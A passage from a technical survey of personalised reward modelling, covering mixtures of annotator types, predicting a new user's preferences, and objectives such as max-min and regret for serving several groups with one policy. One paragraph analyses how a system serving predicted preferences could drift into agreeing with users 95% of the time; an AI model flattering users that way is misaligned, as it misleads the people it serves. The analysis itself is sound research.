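
Wang and colleagues also tested whether an expert's label predicts its behaviour. They trained ten experts on RPR, in which the preferred response reverses depending on an attribute such as clarity or creativity. During training, the prompt stated the attribute. At test time, they removed it and instead increased the weight of the expert they had associated with that attribute. When the sparse expert received all the weight, the model corrected more than 60% of the choices it had got wrong without that expert. Increasing the weight of randomly selected experts also changed many choices, though less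 effectively. The labels are therefore informative, but part of the effect arises because the sparse experts differ so much from one another.

All this makes the sparse experts easier to describe, but they describe prompts rather than annotators. If the router sends a prompt to a single expert, the model represents only one set of preferences for that prompt and treats any disagreement between annotators as chance. In the earlier 70/30 example, a single type and an even split between two types fitted the anonymous comparisons equally well. In such a case, the sparsity penalty favours the single expert while MiCRo's penalty favours the even split, so the choice of penalty determines how much annotators appear to disagree.

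The penalty on correlated experts squares the correlation, so it penalises two experts with exactly opposite preferences as heavily as two identical ones. It also discourages experts that agree on most things and differ on a few, as most real types of people probably do. A developer who wants to find groups of people should leave this penalty out, or at least check whether the same groups appear without it.

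### Adapting the experts with 50 examples

Distinct experts are useful in practice because reweighting them can produce new preferences, which is impossible if all the experts score responses alike. Wang and colleagues tested this by freezing the 20 experts from preference-700K and updating only the router, using 50 RPR comparisons for each of seven attributes.

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Gain |
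|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 points |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 points |
| Sparse | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 points |

The models start below 50% accuracy because several of the attributes conflict with ordinary preferences. The sparse model's accuracy rose from 30% to 81% for humour. For factual accuracy, which most annotators already value, the model improved only from 79% to 84%, below the 89% of the version without a penalty. Five examples were enough for an average gain of 14 points.

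The comparison is a fair test of the penalties because all three versions use the same backbone, router and adaptation method. But a single attribute is much simpler than a person's full set of preferences. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark for predicting individual users' preferences, adaptation raised the sparse model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the version without a penalty and by 0.9 points for MiCRo.

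### Real annotators

The groups in MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO came from researchers' instructions, poll results and invented personalities. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used real annotators instead. Their data are paid workers' comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with an ID for each worker.

Shashidhar and colleagues present an algorithm that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. The clusters share some parameters, but each has its own reward vector. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster under which their choices are most probable. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it uses hard assignment without mixing weights. In the experiment, however, Shashidhar and colleagues formed the clusters differently. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, together with a vector of 16 numbers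 for each of 21 workers. They then split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their vectors and trained a reward model for each group.

The pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the personalised models align better with each group, but the evidence is weak. All three accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the models have learned little about anyone's preferences. A test set of 10,000 comparisons would give each figure a standard error of 0.5 points, about as large as the second group's improvement. The pooled model's accuracy is also reported only overall. If each group model was tested only on its own members' choices, it should be compared with the pooled model's accuracy on those same choices, because one group may be easier to predict.

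The similarities between workers don't establish that there are types either. With 21 workers and vectors of eight numbers, the most similar pair that Shashidhar and colleagues list has a similarity of 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 random vectors of that length form 210 pairs, and we would expect about one of those pairs to be above 0.80. With 40 workers and vectors of 16 numbers, the highest similarity they list is 0.68, and we would again expect about one pair of random vectors to be above that. The pairs they list as most similar also change when the vectors grow from eight numbers to 16 for the same number of workers.

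The study also does not connect the two groups to anything else about the workers, such as their age or the summary length and style they preferred. A developer with annotator IDs could check for such connections. For length, they can calculate how often each group chooses the longer response, then refit the mixture with length as a feature whose weight can vary from person to person. If the groups disappear, they differed mainly in their preference for length. The same test works for simple markers of style, such as bullet points or an apologetic tone. For demographics, the developer can try to predict responsibilities from survey answers and test the predictions on annotators not used to fit them. If the predictions fail, the groups may still be real but unrelated to the surveyed demographics. Either test should use annotators with enough comparisons to make their responsibilities clear,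 because uncertain responsibilities would hide a real connection.

These research experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters. They show that developers could build such mixtures at moderate cost, but they aren't evidence that any company uses one to train a commercial assistant.

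## Predicting the preferences of an individual user

A fitted mixture can also predict the choices of people who weren't among the annotators. The rewards need no further training, so the developer only has to use a few comparisons from a new user to infer which hidden type that user probably belongs to.

### Placing a new user

Before the user has chosen anything, the mixing weights give the best estimate of the user's type. If 20% of people belong to a minority type, a new user belongs to it with probability 0.20. Each choice then updates that probability by Bayes' rule. This is the same calculation as in the E-step, and it uses the user's comparisons $\mathcal{C}$ to compute a responsibility $\gamma_k$ for each type $k$.

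Suppose members of the minority choose a brief answer over a long one with probability 0.8, and everyone else does so with probability 0.2. Each choice of a brief answer multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the minority by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 4 and become 1 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 16 to 1.

| Brief answers chosen in a row | Probability of the minority type | Probability that the next choice is brief |
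|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Many minority users take more than three comparisons to place. Only 51% of them would choose the brief answer all three times. Another 38% would choose the long answer once, which cancels one of the brief choices and leaves the probability that they belong to the minority at 0.50.

Across all users, always predicting the long answer is right 68% of the time. One comparison per user doesn't improve on that, because choosing the brief answer raises the probability that the user is the minority type only to 0.50, where either prediction is equally good. Two comparisons raise the accuracy to 74%, and knowing every user's type would raise it to 80%.

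The mixing weights describe the annotators, who may not resemble the users. If the minority makes up only 5% of users, three choices of the brief response raise the probability that a user belongs to it to 0.77 instead of 0.94. Once users have made some choices, a developer can re-estimate the weights by running EM on those choices with the rewards fixed.

The formula also assumes that a user's type never changes. Someone who wants brief answers at work may want long ones about a hobby, but after ten brief choices at work, it would take ten long ones to cancel the evidence. One remedy is to shrink the accumulated log-odds before adding each new choice. If they shrink by a fifth each time, three long choices are enough to reverse the evidence from ten brief ones. However, the evidence can then never exceed the equivalent of five choices, however consistent the user is. Another option is to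 let the mixing weights depend on the prompt, as mixture-of-experts rewards do.

### Average the probabilities, not the rewards

To predict the user's next choice, the developer averages the types' probabilities:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\mathcal{C})=\sum_k\gamma_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

The prediction should average the choice probabilities of the different types. Averaging their rewards first and then applying the logistic function gives a different answer. Suppose a user is equally likely to belong to either of two types, whose reward gaps between the first and second responses are 3 and −1. The first type chooses the first response with probability 0.95, and the second type chooses it with probability 0.27, so the correct prediction is the average, 0.61. Applying the logistic function to the average gap of 1 gives 0.73.

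Averaging the reward gaps instead of the probabilities can reverse the prediction. If a user has a 40% probability of belonging to a type with a gap of 6 and a 60% probability of belonging to a type with a gap of −2, the average gap is 1.2, which gives a preference probability of 0.77. Averaging the two types' preference probabilities gives the correct prediction, 0.47. It also means that a type can't move the prediction by more than the user's probability of belonging to it, however extreme its reward. This matters most for small types, whose fitted gaps are often much too large.

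In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem with training one policy for many users. The fitted rewards had very different scales for different users, which made the policy harder to train. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This change improved the policies in their simulated navigation task.

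### Choosing a response or asking a question

The same average win rate can guide the choice of response when the user's type is uncertain. Here are three candidate responses to one prompt, with each response's average win rate against the other two:

| Response | Type 1's reward | Type 2's reward | Win rate, type 1 | Win rate, type 2 | Win rate if the types are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
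| A | 2 | −2 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A system that serves the most likely type would show A as soon as the probability of type 1 passed 0.5. Averaging selects C until that probability passes 0.70, because A is such a poor choice for a type 2 user, who would prefer it in only 3% of comparisons. Picking the most likely type is simpler, requires running only one reward model, and does little harm once that type's probability is close to 1.

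The system can also ask the user to compare another pair first. How much should it expect to learn? If $p_k$ is type $k$'s probability of choosing the first response and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the expected information about the type is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\sum_k\gamma_k H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Type 1's probability | Type 2's probability | Average prediction | Information, in bits |
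|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

It isn't enough to ask about pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. In the first row, both types are indifferent, so the answer is random and gives no information about which type the user is.

A question is useful for the current response only if the answer could change that response. Suppose the two types are equally likely and prefer the first response in a pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The user's answer then raises the probability of one type to 0.8, and the system shows A or B, which wins 69% of comparisons on average, up from 61%. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the answer raises the probability of one type only to 0.6, so the system would still show C and the answer could only help with later prompts.

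In experiments, choosing questions carefully reduces the number a user must answer. In the simulated control tasks of Poddar and colleagues, choosing informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that 15 chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. Their system tracks the direction in which its estimate of a user's preferences is least certain, then generates two responses that differ mainly in that direction.

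Questions that separate the types well may also reveal things the user would rather keep private. Suppose 60% of the minority type and 10% of everyone else share a religious belief. If a user chooses the brief answer in three comparisons, the estimated probability that they hold that belief rises from 20% to 57%, although no question mentioned religion. Even if a developer avoids asking about sensitive subjects, anyone who can see the user's type and knows which traits are common among its members can still make such inferences. Storing the responsibilities only on the user's device would limit who can make them.

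A system that serves predicted preferences may also tell users what they like to hear. If a user chooses an answer that agrees with them over one that corrects them 57% of the time, the reward gap is 0.3. If the starting model produces both answers equally often, the best policy with $\beta=0.1$ agrees with the user 95% of the time. The developer could personalise only features such as length and tone, and use one shared reward for accuracy. A mixture fitted to whole comparisons doesn't separate these parts, so the developer has to build the separation into the model.

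### Users who combine tastes

A responsibility of 0.5 means that the user belongs to one of two types and the evidence doesn't show which. It doesn't mean that the user's tastes lie halfway between them. Several methods describe such in-between people directly, by giving user $i$ a weight for each of $B$ shared rewards:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y).$$

A person who weights two shared rewards equally, with gaps of 3 and −1 between the first and second responses, has an overall gap of 1 and chooses the first response with probability 0.73. Averaging the rewards is therefore correct for someone with mixed tastes, but not for someone whose type is unknown.

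*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the shared rewards and the annotators' weights together by maximum likelihood. Each person's weights are non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, the shared rewards stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, which is a small logistic regression. PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) uses the same formula but allows negative weights, so that one shared reward can represent both a taste for long answers and a taste for short ones. It finds its starting values by factorising the table of who preferred what, which requires several people to judge the same pairs. People in PRISM don't judge the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues added 50 simulated judgements per prompt.

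In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, especially since the shared rewards came from simulated users. But most people might have liked some of the changes. A test against answers adapted to a different volunteer would show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

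Users can also describe their preferences in words instead of answering comparisons. PRISM's participants wrote their own instructions for a chatbot, and answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A language model simulated the users in this test, so the results are weaker evidence than the volunteers' choices.

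Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum and ask how many annotators the shared rewards need. Suppose $m$ annotators make $n$ comparisons each. With many annotators, their bound on the difference between the average loss in the data and in the population is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

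Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of people's average losses, and $g$ depends only on the confidence level. More comparisons per person shrink only the first term. If the two variances are equal, going from one comparison per person to an unlimited number improves the bound no more than doubling the number of people does. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each person makes one. But the bound concerns how well the data represent the population, and estimating a person's own weights still takes several comparisons from that person.

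### An encoder, merged models and calibration

The other continuous methods don't learn weights for shared rewards. Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, trains an encoder network that takes a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a vector describing that user. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input. Training maximises the same kind of lower bound on the likelihood as EM's $F$, with the encoder replacing the E-step. The encoder's distribution is only approximate, but computing it takes one pass through the network.

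In one test, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who judged responses by helpfulness and one who judged them by honesty, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. Given a few of the user's answers, a VPL reward based on Llama 2 7B predicted 76% of choices, against 47% for a pooled reward. With four such users and the much smaller GPT-2, VPL predicted 61% and the pooled reward 53%. Removing the pairs on which users agreed makes a pooled reward look as bad as possible. VPL still did better than the pooled reward when a quarter of the user's answers were wrong. The encoder placed the two users in separate clusters, so a two-type mixture might have done just as well.

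Bayesian pairwise merging starts from rewards that the developer has defined, such as clarity or style, and needs no data from other users. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one expert model per reward, infer a posterior distribution over the user's weights from comparisons, and average the experts' parameters using the mean of that distribution as the weights. With 100 comparisons from each simulated persona, the merged model beat an equal merge of all the experts in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. They also had pairs of personas judge each other's models, a control that the test with volunteers lacked, and in all six pairs each persona preferred its own model.

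The Bayesian part is less convincing. Maximum-likelihood weights gave outputs that were preferred more often than those from the posterior mean in all three tasks, plausibly because the prior pulls the weights towards an equal merge. For radiology summaries, the posterior mean won only 28% of decided comparisons. Training a separate policy for each persona with DPO also did better at 100 comparisons, although it takes far more compute per user. The posterior's 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time with 10 or 25 comparisons, but only in simulations that followed the model's own assumptions. Intervals from the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so these few comparisons had added very little information.

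People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes a pooled reward model and fits each annotator's 0–100 ratings as a slope times the model's reward plus an offset. Few ratings make for unreliable estimates, so PEBS pulls each one towards the population average:

$$\hat\theta_i=\omega_i\,\hat\theta_i^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_i)\,\hat\theta^{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_i},$$

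where $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $V_i$ the sampling variance of person $i$'s own estimate. On 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3. Separate fits without the pull towards the average gave 23.7.

The reward model still predicted 68.3% of comparisons correctly with PEBS, because multiplying every reward by a positive slope and adding a constant offset can't change which of two responses scores higher. The method therefore corrects for differences in how people rate, but it can't learn which responses each person prefers. Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency could replace a person's own ratings. Only the link between gender and offsets remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

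### Gains that depend on who measures them

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices on PRISM, with fewer than four comparisons per person, against 61% for a pooled reward. On the Reddit summary comparisons, with 150 examples from each training worker and 50 from each new worker, LoRe was right about 67% of the time, against 64% for the pooled reward. It's odd that the gain is much larger on PRISM, where each person provides so much less evidence. None of the baselines gives a new user someone else's weights, a comparison that would show how much of the PRISM gain comes from learning that person's preferences.

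PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated, gives a direct reason for caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tests several of the same methods on it. The table gives their accuracy in the setting with the most diverse users. PAL places each user between a few learned prototypes.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
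|---|---|---|
| Reference reward model | 77.3% | 58.8% |
| Pooled reward | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| PReF | – | 87.7% |
| Lee and colleagues' own method | – | 95.3% |

LoRe beats the pooled reward by seven points in one table and loses to it in the other. The reference model's scores differ by 18 points between the tables, so the two tests can't have had the same set-up. In each table, the best method is the one proposed in the same paper. PReF scored 94.4% on users from the training data but 81.1% on new ones, which suggests that it overfitted to the training users.

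A pooled reward is evidently hard to beat, so developers should include one as a baseline in any test of personalisation. A mixture fitted by EM would be just as useful a baseline, but none of these results includes one. PAL is the closest method to such a mixture, and it scored only 59% with new users on PRISM.

### Types or a continuum

The two kinds of model can have the same number of shared parameters, because eight types and eight shared rewards both need eight output heads. They differ in what the developer must learn about each person, which with types is only a choice from a short list. In the earlier example, where the two types are equally common and have choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, only 2% of people are assigned to the wrong type after nine comparisons. If the developer instead estimates one person's choice probability without assuming types, the standard error after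 nine comparisons is 0.13 when the true value is 0.8.

However, the model can quickly become confident in a wrong assignment. Suppose a user has no preference between brief and long answers, but the model contains only the two opposed types, which are equally common. After nine comparisons, there is a 51% chance that the model assigns this user to one type with probability above 0.98. The responsibilities measure only how well each type fits relative to the other, so one can be close to 1 even when neither type fits. A developer can catch some of these cases by checking whether the user's most likely type predicts their choices better than the pooled reward does, and can add an indifferent type if indifferent users are common.

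Combinations of traits are harder for types to handle. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users with seven attributes, such as length and formality, and gave each user a preference on two of them, which makes 84 different users. A mixture would need 84 types to fit all of them exactly, while seven shared rewards with positive and negative weights are enough. On this dataset, PReF's adapted responses won 85% of comparisons after 20 user answers, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL. Real traits may occur in a few common bundles, in which case fewer types would be enough. A mixture can also use many types, as in the particle algorithm of Li and colleagues, but it then loses most of the simplicity that made types attractive.

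Types are easier to inspect because a developer can read a sample of each type's favourite responses and test a handful of policies before release, whereas continuous weights allow an unlimited number of policies. Shared rewards are also harder to interpret because they aren't unique. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that mixing the shared rewards together and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. GPT-4 produced sensible labels for PReF's main directions, including "Informal vs. Formal", but the users were simulated and the researchers had chosen their traits in advance.

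The published tests don't settle how people vary. VPL's simulated users came in two or four types, and the PReF users were designed as combinations. In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, each user closely follows one of ten reward models, so LoRe's seven-point gain there came on a population close to a ten-type mixture.

A developer could combine types with individual estimates by replacing the population average in PEBS's formula with the average of the user's most likely type. A new user would start with that type's reward weights, and $\omega_i$ would rise as their comparisons accumulated, so the estimate for someone who fitted no type would move away from that starting point. With only a few answers per user, the estimates would depend mostly on the types.

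## Training one model for several groups

Sometimes a system has no evidence about a user's type, so it can't adapt to it. A developer may also want everyone to get the same answer on matters of fact or safety. In either case, one policy has to serve all the types. Even perfectly estimated rewards don't determine what that policy should be, because they show how the types disagree but not whose preferences should take priority.

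### Three objectives

Let $V_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_k(x,y)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under type $k$'s reward function, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy that a developer would train for type $k$ alone. The type's regret is what it loses by getting $\pi$ instead of its own policy:

$$R_k(\pi)=V_k(\pi_k)-V_k(\pi).$$

The developer could maximise the average reward, maximise the reward of the worst-off type (max-min), or minimise the largest regret:

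$$\max_\pi\sum_k\alpha_k V_k(\pi),\qquad \max_\pi\min_k V_k(\pi),\qquad \min_\pi\max_k R_k(\pi).$$

In training, each objective also includes the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the example below omits. In the example, the policy has to answer one prompt with response A, B or C.

| Response | Type 1's reward (70%) | Type 2's reward (30%) | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
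|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | **4.5** | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2 | **1** |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 3 |

Each objective selects a different response, and choosing at random among the responses would not improve any of these results. The average is highest for A because most people belong to type 1. Max-min selects C, type 2's favourite, although compared with A, type 1 loses three units and type 2 gains only two. Response B gives each type one unit less than its favourite, so it has the smallest worst-case regret.

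Of the three objectives, only the average uses the mixing weights. The other two treat a type with 1% of the annotators the same as a type with half of them. This is intentional, but it makes them sensitive to errors in the fitted mixture. If EM fits a type to a few careless annotators and gives it extreme reward gaps, that type can determine the whole policy.

### When no comparison changes but the policy does

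Pairwise comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. In the example, adding 5 to all of type 2's rewards raises its scores for A, B and C to 6, 7 and 8 without changing any annotator's choice probabilities. But max-min now selects A, where the lowest reward is 6, so type 2 gets its least favourite response instead of its favourite, C. The average still selects A, because every response's average rises by the same 1.5. Regret doesn't change, because the constant cancels between $V_k(\pi_k)$ and $V_k(\pi)$.

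Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about this problem in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If a rule combines the types' rewards for a response into one score, and must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preference data, then under weak conditions it has to be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards. Among affine rules they favour the average over users, since any other weights would count people unequally. The theorem doesn't exclude regret, because regret also depends on a type's rewards for responses other than the one being scored.

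Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of a reward gap, but that size only measures how consistently a type chooses. If type 2's annotators were less attentive, their gaps and regrets would shrink, and the policy would favour them less. If a given gap instead matters three times as much to type 2 as to type 1, we can multiply type 2's rewards by three. Maximising the average then selects B instead of A, and the smallest worst-case regret comes from giving B 60% of the time and C 40%.

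Developers can normalise the rewards before combining them, but each way of doing so involves a value judgement.

| Normalisation | Value judgement |
|---|---|
| Subtract the type's average reward under the starting model | The starting model is a fair baseline, even if it already suits some types better than others |
| Subtract the reward of the type's own best policy | Each type has a claim to its ideal, however costly that ideal is to everyone else |
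| Subtract the type's lowest reward | The worst possible response is equally bad for everyone |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | Types that are nearly indifferent count as much as types with strong preferences |
| Replace the reward with the response's win rate against others | How often a response wins matters, and by how much it wins matters less |

These choices affect the max-min policy. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, subtracting each type's average reward leads the policy to produce B 89% of the time and C 11%. Subtracting each type's lowest reward instead changes the split to 67% and 33%. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies estimation noise in any type whose true preferences are weak.

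### Updating for the worst-off type

Chakraborty and colleagues chose max-min because of the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the lowest individual utility. Their algorithm finds the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise that type's reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. When another type has the lowest average, the updates switch to that type's reward. If two types want opposite things, the policy moves back and forth around the point where their rewards are equal. The algorithm as printed compares the fitted rewards directly, so their arbitrary constants affect which type gets the next update.

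They tested it on the pairs of simulated groups described earlier. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each policy better than the base model, Tulu2-7B. The single-reward policies were trained either on groups of equal size or on data in which the first group of each pair outnumbered the second ten to one.

| Group | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
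|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert answers | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise answers | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly answers | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Max-min improves win rates by 0.8 to 8.0 points over a single reward trained on balanced data. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, and gains of this size could easily be due to chance. Compared with a single reward trained on the 10:1 data, max-min improves win rates by 10 to 15 points for the minority groups and by at most 2.4 points for the majorities. The minority result is more convincing because all three gains are large.

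Much of the harm in the 10:1 data therefore seems to come from the imbalance, which a developer could correct with less computation than max-min training. Once EM has estimated the types, the developer can give each type's data equal weight and fit one reward. Balancing alone brings all three minority groups back above 50%.

One policy can please the simple-answer and expert-answer groups despite their opposite instructions. The pooled reward's accuracies suggested that these groups often agree, so some of the improvement probably comes from qualities that both value. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single-reward policy wrote long positive reviews, while the max-min policy wrote short positive ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so this test is easier than one with opposed groups.

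### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues start from the policies that EM-DPO trained for each type and use $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as type $k$'s reward. Their practical algorithm gives each type a weight $w_k$, equal at the start. Each round, it weights annotator $i$ by $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, runs weighted DPO on 250 batches, and measures each type's regret $R_k$. It then multiplies each type's weight by a factor of $\exp(\eta R_k)$, which shifts weight towards types with higher regret. Because an annotator's responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$ sum to one across types, equal type weights make every annotator count the same, so the first round is ordinary DPO.

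How far the weights move from there depends on whether the update factors accumulate from round to round. If they do, then with the reported $\eta=0.01$ and 20 rounds, a type whose regret stayed at 3.5 while the others had none would end up with twice the weight of each other type. The printed update doesn't carry over the previous weights, so the difference would stay below 4%, and training would be hardly distinguishable from ordinary DPO.

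| Policy | Worst-case regret, opinion data | Worst-case regret, personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Regret aggregation lowers worst-case regret by 46% on the opinion data and 17% on the personality data, compared with ordinary DPO. On the personality data, another type's regret rises from 1.46 to 1.74. The objective allows this because it depends only on the worst-off type's regret.

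These regrets come from the learned policies' implicit rewards, not the rewards that generated the data. EM-DPO had only partly separated the opposed personalities, so a low regret for a learned type doesn't show that any actual personality is well served. Measuring regret against the personalities' true rewards, which were known, would have been a stronger test.

A type's own policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty, but the regret formula leaves out the penalty. Another policy can therefore get a higher reward than the type's own by moving further from the starting model, which makes the regret negative. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regrets as zero, so a zero in their results may reflect a larger departure from the starting model instead of a policy that suits the type perfectly.

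### Mixing policies after training

A developer who already has a policy for each type can combine them without further reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, multiply the policies together, each raised to a power, and rescale:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k=1.$$

They prove that this form is optimal for max-min with the KL penalty, after a particular normalisation of the rewards. The proof swaps the maximum over policies and the minimum over types, which shows that the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the rewards. Max-min therefore differs from the average objective only in its weights, which depend on the types' rewards instead of their shares.

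Their normalisation turns each reward into $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting this into the max-min objective makes the starting model cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

MPO thus minimises the policy's largest KL divergence from any type's policy. This amounts to minimising the worst-case regret with the penalty included, so the arbitrary constants have no effect. The scale of the rewards still affects the result, because a type with larger reward gaps has a more concentrated policy, and other policies diverge from it more.

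In the three-response example, with $\beta=1$ and a starting model that produces each response equally often, MPO gives type 1 a weight of 0.47. The resulting policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.36, 0.38 and 0.26. Picking one of the two types' policies at random would give 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Multiplying the policies favours the compromise B because a response needs a reasonable probability under both to be likely in the result, whereas random selection often gives a type the response it likes least.

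Wang, Gui and colleagues tested MPO on three objectives chosen in advance (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), not on hidden annotator types. They trained a separate policy for each objective from Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT models then judged the results against the starting model.

| Method | Lowest win rate of the three, $\beta=0.5$ | Lowest win rate of the three, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 53.1% | 46.3% |
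| Reward Soups (equal weights) | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 44.6% |

MPO has the highest minimum in both settings. At $\beta=0.1$, however, every method does worse than the starting model on at least one objective, so the unchanged model is better by the max-min criterion. In that setting the humorous policy got a weight close to zero because the harmless policy was already humorous enough. A zero weight in MPO therefore doesn't mean that the resulting policy does badly on that objective.

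The policies from EM-DPO share a starting model, and MPO could combine them directly, although Wang, Gui and colleagues leave unobserved preferences to future work. Combining the policies saves training, but the system must keep all $K$ of them in memory when it runs. The formula applies to whole responses, so a system that multiplied the policies' probabilities one token at a time would only approximate it.

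### The average reward and who made each choice

Shirali and colleagues show that fitting one reward to everybody's choices optimises something other than the average reward, so a developer who wants only that average may still need to estimate the types. With unlimited data, pooled DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included.

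In one example, there are two equally common types of annotator. One type gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average. If A and B appear equally often and C makes up 2% of the alternatives, pooled DPO also ranks B first. If C makes up 4%, it ranks A first, although nobody's preferences have changed. With rewards estimated from real opinion surveys, changing how often each answer option appeared could also alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

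Pooled DPO's result is less clearly a failure in another example from Shirali and colleagues, where one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers a medium length. Pooled DPO favours medium summaries, which they call promoting mediocrity because either extreme has a higher average reward. But max-min would also choose medium summaries under the rewards they assign, since every group gives medium summaries a reward of 1 and two groups give each extreme 0. Whether this choice is a mistake or a fair compromise therefore depends on the objective.

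Shirali and colleagues also prove that you can't in general tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward. For example, the earlier 80/20 population chooses A 52.2% of the time, exactly as often as a single type with a slight preference for A would, but its average reward gap is −0.42. The linear model is an exception if the feature differences vary freely around zero, as explained earlier.

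One remedy needs only pairs of choices by the same person. Those pairs let a developer estimate how much the reward gap varies across annotators, and the pooled preference rate is then approximately

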